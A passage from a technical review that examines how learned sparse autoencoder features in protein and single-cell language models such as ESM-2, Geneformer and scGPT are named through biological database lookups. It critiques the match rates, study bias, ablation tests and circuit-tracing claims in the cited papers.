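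In Lussana and colleagues' tests, PhosX did as well as or better than most methods that rely on known targets. But Müller-Dott and colleagues found that the z-score became less accurate when they added targets predicted from the same sequence measurements to a curated list. The two studies used different rules to assign targets, which may explain the disagreement. Closely related kinases also prefer similar sequences, so PhosX can give an inactive kinase a high score because a related one is active. Lussana and colleagues tested PhosX on 28 well-studied kinases, and its accuracy for kinases without known targets remains unmeasured.

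## Protein and single-cell models: learned features looked up in biological databases

P-NET and the kinase scores start with a list of names. Researchers who study protein and cell language models usually work in the opposite order, training a sparse autoencoder first and then looking up its features in a database.

The share of features with names is an imperfect measure of how much biology a model has learned, because it also depends on how complete the database is and how close a match the researchers require. An unnamed feature may detect something biologists have never described, something they have described but not entered in the database, or nothing of biological interest.

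### Matching protein features to Swiss-Prot

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long. ESM-2 is a language model trained on a large collection of these chains to predict hidden amino acids from the others. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied the smallest version of ESM-2, which has six layers of 320 units. They trained sparse autoencoders with 10,240 features for each layer.

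The names came from Swiss-Prot, the part of the protein database UniProt that curators have reviewed. Swiss-Prot labels stretches of a protein as, for example, a binding site or a domain (a section with its own structure or function). Simon and Zou used 433 of these labels and 50,000 proteins. They used half of the proteins to find matches between features and labels, and the other half to check those matches.

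A label often covers much more of the protein than the feature does. One feature is active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. It made no false detections in the test proteins, but it covered only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids, so an ordinary F1 score would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted precision by amino acid and recall by domain:

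$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{active amino acids with the label}}{\text{all active amino acids}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{labelled domains with an active amino acid}}{\text{all labelled domains}}.$$

With this definition, the feature's recall and F1 are both 1. They calculated F1 at five activation thresholds, from 0 to 80% of the feature's maximum, and kept the highest score. A match counted if its F1 was above 0.5 in both halves of the data. Checking both halves is important because 10,240 features, 433 labels and five thresholds give about 22 million combinations, some of which will fit by luck. The check is less strict if closely related proteins fall in both halves.

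Counting recall by domain gives a narrow feature the name of a broad region. The label "tyrosine recombinase" identifies the proteins that activate the feature, but not the two particular positions in them where it activates.

| What Simon and Zou matched | Number per layer | Most matches in any layer | Most distinct labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2's own units | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
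| Autoencoder features after shuffling ESM-2's weights | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

The autoencoder produced 55 times as many matches as the units did, but it also has 32 times as many features. Of its features, 25% had a match, compared with 14% of the units. The increase from 15 matched labels to 143 is better evidence that the units mix several meanings, although a larger dictionary also has more chances to match a rare label.

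The last row of the table is a control. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, trained new autoencoders and repeated the search. No feature matched a biological label, so the original matches depend on what ESM-2 learned. But hundreds of features still corresponded closely to single types of amino acid. Such features can come from the input alone, so we learn little about the model by naming them.

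Study bias can enter before the lookup begins. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot labels. They made this comparison on a fifth of the first half of the data, using the 135 labels common enough to test there. This method favored autoencoders that reproduced what Swiss-Prot already covers well, and it could have rejected one that was better at finding rare or undescribed patterns.

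The match rates may also differ in larger models. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the approach to a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters, compared with 8 million in the version Simon and Zou used. It uses autoencoders that arrange their features in a hierarchy, which might suit a database with both broad and narrow labels.

### False alarms that turn out to be missing labels

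Over all layers, Swiss-Prot labels matched fewer than 20% of the features. Gaps in the labels can prevent a match even when the feature is a perfect detector. Suppose a feature is active in every domain of some type and nowhere else, and Swiss-Prot has recorded only a share $r$ of those domains. The feature finds every recorded domain, so its recall is 1. Its activity in the unrecorded domains counts as false, so its precision is $r$ if it is active on equally many amino acids in each domain. Then

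$$F_1=\frac{2r}{1+r},$$

which is above 0.5 only if $r$ is above one third. With 80% of the domains on record, the feature scores 0.89. With 30% on record it scores 0.46 and gets no name. In an enrichment test, a half-filled entry has a similar effect.

Simon and Zou found real examples among the apparent false alarms. One feature is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. Only one of the proteins that strongly activated it lacked the Nudix label. The surrounding sequence in that protein closely resembled a Nudix box, and InterPro, another protein database, lists a Nudix motif for the protein. They found an unlabelled peptidase domain in the same way, using another feature. A third feature suggested binding sites in enzymes without binding-site labels, but Simon and Zou say confirming these would need further work.

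Agreement with InterPro is good evidence that Swiss-Prot lacks a label. But much of InterPro also comes from computer models of sequence patterns, so this agreement is weaker evidence about what the protein does than a laboratory experiment would be.

Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, looked for such gaps automatically. They matched features to more than 20 sources of annotation and compared the three-dimensional structure of the regions where each feature was active. If those regions share a structure that a database has a label for, a protein with that structure but without the label probably has an incomplete entry. In CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by structure, they identified at least 491 missing annotations of topology, meaning a domain's overall fold.

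Silberg and colleagues also tested their 10,240 features on unannotated proteins from environmental samples. In these proteins, 615 of the features picked out regions with a consistent structure, which allowed them to match at least 8,077 of the proteins to ones that biologists have already characterised.

The 491 cases show that an apparent error can be a gap in the database, but not how often this happens. *LAMBDA* reports a counterexample from Evo 2, a language model of DNA. Evo 2's developers had identified a sparse autoencoder feature for prophages, stretches of viral DNA inside a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* tested this feature on its own set of genomes. The feature was active in the right places in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active away from any prophage. A prophage detector based on the feature reached an average correlation of 0.636 with the correct labels, compared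 with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. Activity without a matching label therefore needs separate evidence, such as shared structure, before anyone treats it as a discovery.

### Two atlases of single-cell models

Single-cell models learn from measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives the activity levels themselves. Kendiukhov (March 2026) published atlases of learned features for both models in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*. For each feature, he took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and ran enrichment tests against five databases, including the Gene Ontology and Reactome. A feature counted as annotated if at least one database entry passed at a false discovery rate of 5%.

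| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Units per layer | 1,152 | 512 |
| Learned features, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Annotated features | 52.4% | 31.0% |
| Range between layers | 45.4–58.6% | 28.7–33.9% |
| Cells used to train the autoencoders | K562 | Immune, kidney and lung |

Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT has a lower rate because it receives activity levels instead of ranks, which may spread information more evenly over its features. But the two models were also given different cells. The other model received K562, a leukaemia cell line common in laboratories, while scGPT received cells from three tissues, including 43 types of immune cell. The databases may describe the basic processes of a dividing cell line more fully than the specialised processes of a kidney cell. Running the same cells through both models would help separate the two explanations.

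The number of features is also easy to misread, because it shows how large the dictionaries are, not how many concepts Geneformer represents. Kendiukhov writes that the model represents at least 82,525 biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a compression of more than 70 times. But he set each autoencoder to learn four features per dimension, and there are 18 layers, so the ratio was bound to be close to $4\times18=72$. The same concept can also appear once in every layer, and almost half of the features match no database entry.

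In Geneformer, 58.6% of the features in the first layer had an annotation. The rate fell to 45.4% in the middle of the network, rose to about 56%, and fell again to 47.0% by the last layer. Kendiukhov thinks the middle layers compute more abstract things that don't correspond to single database entries. McGrath and colleagues reached a similar view of AlphaZero, where their chess concepts explained little of the later layers. The low match rates in both models fit this interpretation but don't show what the unnamed features represent.

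Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer's unannotated features were noise. He first tried to group them by shared genes, but only 2 to 3% formed groups. He then clustered features that tend to be active together, and 95 to 98.5% of the unannotated ones fell into a cluster that also contained annotated ones. As he acknowledges, this is almost unavoidable, because each layer has only 6 to 12 clusters, which together cover at least 96% of its features. He concludes that most unannotated features aren't random noise, but that it's unclear whether they have biological meaning.

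### Testing the names by intervention

An annotation describes the genes on which a feature is most active. To test whether the feature also affects the model's predictions for those genes, Kendiukhov ablated 50 richly annotated features in one of Geneformer's middle layers. For each feature, he compared the change in the output for genes in the matching database entry with the change for all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and the ratio was above 2 for 30 of the 50 features.

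This supports the names, but part of the effect follows from how he chose them. Geneformer processes each gene in a cell at its own position, and ablating a feature directly changes only the positions where it is active. An entry matches a feature because the feature is active on many of the entry's genes, so ablation should cause larger changes at those genes even if the entry's title is misleading. A stricter test would compare the entry's genes with other genes on which the feature is equally active.

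The same experiment on scGPT found no such specificity. The median ratio was 0.98, and none of the 50 features exceeded 2. Kendiukhov had not kept the original activity levels, so he had to give every gene a level of 1, which he thinks weakened the result. The experiment doesn't settle whether the names given to scGPT's features describe what those features do.

The most demanding test concerned transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Kendiukhov used K562 cells in which experimenters had turned down one of 100 genes. Of these genes, 48 encode transcription factors whose targets appear in the TRRUST database. Turning down a gene changed at least one learned feature in 92 of the 100 cases. But the top genes of the responding features were enriched for the transcription factor's known targets in only 3 of the 48 cases.

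He repeated the test with autoencoders trained on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from the three tissues, in case K562 cells were too uniform. Five transcription factors passed this time, and none of them was among the original three. If each of the 48 factors had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 2.4 would pass on average. Both counts are close to that, and the lack of overlap also points to chance.

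Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which. The lookup alone can't establish this. TRRUST lists only a fraction of the real targets, as he acknowledges, so a model that represented a transcription factor's unrecorded targets would fail this test. Also, on average only 2.5 features responded to each change, which left few opportunities for a match.

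A comparison that doesn't depend on TRRUST had a similar result. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, ablated features one at a time and recorded which features changed in later layers. He used these links to predict how one gene affects another, then compared the predictions with laboratory measurements for 282,250 gene pairs. The predicted direction was right 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicted and measured effect sizes had a correlation of only 0.038. The predictions rest on lists of each feature's top genes, so they may miss some of the information in the model, but incomplete records of targets can't explain the poor result.

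### Unnamed features among the hubs

Tracing links between features takes a lot of computation, so Kendiukhov at first traced only the 30 features with the richest annotations in each of four Geneformer layers. For each later feature $j$, he calculated

$$d_j=\frac{\bar\Delta_j}{s_j},$$

where $\bar\Delta_j$ is the average change in the feature's activation over the tested cells and $s_j$ is the standard deviation. A link counted if $d_j$ was above 0.5 or below −0.5 and the change had the same direction in more than 70% of cells.

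Choosing features by annotation leaves out every feature without an annotation. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) instead traced all 4,065 features in layer 5 that were active often enough, and found 1,393,850 links. Most features had a few hundred links, but 72 had more than 1,000. Of the 20 features with the most links, which he calls hubs, 8 had no annotation.

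Any study restricted to annotated features would have missed these eight, so the experiment shows a real drawback of that restriction. The results don't support Kendiukhov's broader description of the network of links as "dominated by unannotated hub features". Among all 4,065 features, 46.2% had no annotation, so 20 features drawn at random would include about nine without one, compared with the eight he found. The two features with the most links both have annotations, and the eight unannotated hubs hold 39% of the top 20's links.

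With only 20 hubs, the result is also imprecise. Eight of them were unannotated, so if they were a random sample of well-connected features, the true share of unannotated features could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Among the top 100 hubs, the unannotated share didn't differ clearly from the overall rate. The evidence therefore suggests that annotation doesn't predict how well connected a feature is, not that unannotated features matter more than annotated ones.

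Kendiukhov presents the exhaustive map as a 27-fold expansion over the earlier one, with an average of 343 links per feature compared with 1,737 in the earlier map. Most of that fivefold difference comes from how he measured and counted the links. The earlier study measured effects in 12 later layers, and the exhaustive one in 3. The figure of 1,737 also comes from dividing all 52,116 links in the earlier study by 30 features, although the earlier paper attributes those links to 120 features in four layers. Comparing the same pairs of layers gives a different result.

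| Features in layer 5 | Annotated selection | All active features |
|---|---|---|
| Features traced | 30 | 4,065 |
| Cells per feature | 200 | 20 |
| Average links to layer 6 | 191 | 171 |
| Average links to layer 17 | 62 | 63 |

The richly annotated features had about as many links as the average feature. This agrees with the result for the hubs, but the number of cells still complicates the comparison. If a later feature's changes follow a bell curve and would average zero over a very large number of cells, its $d_j$ would still be above 0.5 or below −0.5 about 4% of the time with 20 cells, but almost never with 200.

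The rule about consistent direction removes some of these accidental links. But each traced feature has nearly 14,000 possible targets in the three later layers, so a 1% rate of accidental links would add about 138. Kendiukhov suggests that using fewer cells may have lowered the number of links by making weak effects harder to detect, but with a fixed threshold for $d_j$, it could also have raised the number. The hubs' link counts, more than 1,300 each, are well above what chance is likely to produce, but the average of 343 may not be.

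A hub, or feature with many links, isn't necessarily important. A feature that is active on many genes has more chances to affect later parts of the network, much as a well-connected pathway in P-NET has more routes to the output. To show that hubs are special, one would have to compare them with other features that are active equally often and measure how much each affects the model's predictions.

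"Unannotated" also means only that one lookup found nothing. In the atlas, Kendiukhov describes searching five databases for each feature's 20 most active genes. For the exhaustive map, he describes searching three databases for the 50 genes whose embeddings are most similar to the feature's direction. Some features could gain or lose their annotation if the procedure changed.

A smaller experiment shows that features without annotations can shift a model's predictions. Kendiukhov had found 14 features that were more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones, and half of them had no annotation. He amplified each in immature cells and checked whether the predicted gene activity became more like that of mature cells. All three features from the last layer moved the prediction in that direction in every cell, and two of them had no annotation. The shifts were tiny, around 0.001 to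 0.003 on a cosine scale, and he questions whether they matter biologically.

A feature's name didn't always help predict the effect of amplifying it. Amplifying a feature annotated "L-amino acid transport" most strongly raised the predicted activity of *CCL3*, a gene involved in inflammation. The names are based on the genes that activate each feature, so, like Network Dissection's names, they don't describe the feature's effect on the output.

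All three studies of single-cell models are preprints by one author, and the experiments that traced all active features used only one layer of one model. That layer showed no relationship between annotation and connectivity, but other layers could.

### Well-studied biology collects more links

Study bias can also affect conclusions about how the named processes are related. In the first tracing study, 52.9% of the links between two annotated Geneformer features joined features that shared at least one database term. Kendiukhov considers this far above chance because there are thousands of terms. But he had chosen the source features for their rich annotations, and some linked pairs shared more than 100 terms.

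A feature with that many terms will often share one with an unrelated feature. Suppose a source feature matches a tenth of all the terms in use, and its target has eight terms, about the average for an annotated feature in the Geneformer atlas. If the two sets of terms had nothing to do with each other, the chance of at least one shared term would be

$$1-0.9^8=0.57.$$

The real share of terms per source feature may be lower, and terms in a database aren't independent. Shuffling the annotations among features with the same number of terms would give a proper baseline for the 52.9%.

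This percentage also depends on which autoencoders are used. With autoencoders trained on several tissues, 68.8% of the links joined features with a shared term when Geneformer processed K562 cells, and 68.5% did when it processed cells from those tissues. Geneformer was the same in every case, so part of the apparent order in its computation comes from the features chosen to describe it.

Kendiukhov also counted links between database terms instead of between features. Disease-related terms had a median of 14 links, compared with 3 for other terms. Links between disease-related terms were more likely to appear in both Geneformer and scGPT. He concludes that the models represent disease-relevant biology most robustly.

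Study bias could produce the same pattern. Biologists have studied disease genes heavily, so more features will match disease-related terms, and a term that matches more features has more links. This would happen in both models because their annotations come from the same databases. The comparison group is also very small, with only 53 terms, because the other 1,073 of the 1,126 terms counted as related to disease.

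The databases also determine which links look new. Kendiukhov classed a link as known if the two terms share at least three genes, and found that 29,864 of the links between annotated features (80.5%) didn't meet this condition. He describes them as candidates for new biology. Their absence from the database is a reason to investigate them, but two processes can have a well-known relationship without sharing genes, and his own gene-level comparison gives little reason to trust the predictions.

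Shared names can also be a poor guide to which features have overlapping effects. Kendiukhov ablated features in groups of three and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. For seven single-pathway groups, the joint effect averaged 59% of the sum, which means the effects overlapped. If each feature alone had an effect of 1, all three together would have an effect of about 1.8 instead of 3. The one group that combined DNA repair with cell division gave 56%, so the overlap was no greater for features with the same pathway name. However, one mixed group is too few to generalise from, and the two processes are closely related.

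### Naming beyond the known gene sets

Databases make it possible to check the more than 100,000 features in Kendiukhov's atlases, which nobody could inspect by hand, and public databases let other researchers repeat the same test. But a lookup can only assign names already on record, which is a severe limit for short protein motifs. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database had only about 350 curated motifs as of 2025, because identifying one by experiment takes a lot of work.

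Many proteins also lack basic labels. Of the 15,133 human proteins in the data for *Graph2GO*, a method for predicting protein function, 5,716 had no annotated domain. A learned feature that is most active on such proteins is unlikely to match a domain label, even if the pattern it detects is regular.

Simon and Zou tried to get around this by having a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe the features in sentences. For each feature, they gave Claude about 40 proteins that activated it to different degrees, along with Swiss-Prot's information about them. Claude wrote a description and then used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. For 1,200 randomly chosen features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72.

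Description quality barely correlated (0.11) with how well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot label. This is evidence that many features without a matching label still respond to a pattern regular enough to describe. For example, one feature responds to a hexapeptide beta helix, a structural pattern that has no Swiss-Prot label and occurs in proteins with different functions. Claude's description of that feature predicted activation less well than the descriptions of features for more familiar motifs.

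This method reduces the dependence on labels but doesn't remove it. Claude received Swiss-Prot's text both when it wrote the description and when it made the predictions, so it had more information about well-studied proteins. Simon and Zou also excluded features for which they found fewer than 20 strongly activating proteins. A feature for a rare pattern in little-studied proteins would be the hardest to describe and the most likely to be excluded.

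Experiments on the proteins themselves can check features without relying on anyone's descriptions. Deep mutational scanning measures the effects of many single mutations on a protein's function. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares such measurements with features that match annotations such as "kinase domain". Mutations that reduced the activation of one of these features at more positions caused a greater loss of function, although the features were not trained on the measurements. The comparison needs only activations and experimental results, so researchers could also apply it to unnamed features. If weaker activation of those features predicted a loss of function equally well, that would be good evidence that they detect something important.

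Researchers can also use annotations earlier, when they build or train the tool that produces the features. *PLM-eXplain* splits a protein model's embedding into hand-crafted named features and a compressed remainder. It reports high accuracy on three classification tasks, but as with Steerling-8B, the overall accuracy doesn't show how much the named features contribute.

Training features directly on database labels would make the names more reliable, but the features could inherit the labels' omissions, as in Steerling-8B. Silberg and colleagues could find missing labels because they trained their features without labels.

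The published match rates for Geneformer and scGPT are broken down by layer and database, so they average over well-studied and little-studied genes. To test how much study bias affects these rates, one could group the learned features by how many annotations their top genes have and calculate the share in each group that gets a name. A higher share for well-studied genes wouldn't be conclusive, because these genes also tend to be active in more tissues, and a model may represent them better for that reason. One could also replace each feature's top genes with random genes that have equally many annotations and repeat the lookup. This would show how many matches come from the annotations alone.

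Old versions of the databases would allow an even simpler test. Researchers could look up the same features in the 2015 Gene Ontology and in the current one, as Tomczak and colleagues did with their list of influenza genes. The model and its activations would be unchanged, so any feature that gained a name would have gained it because the database had grown.
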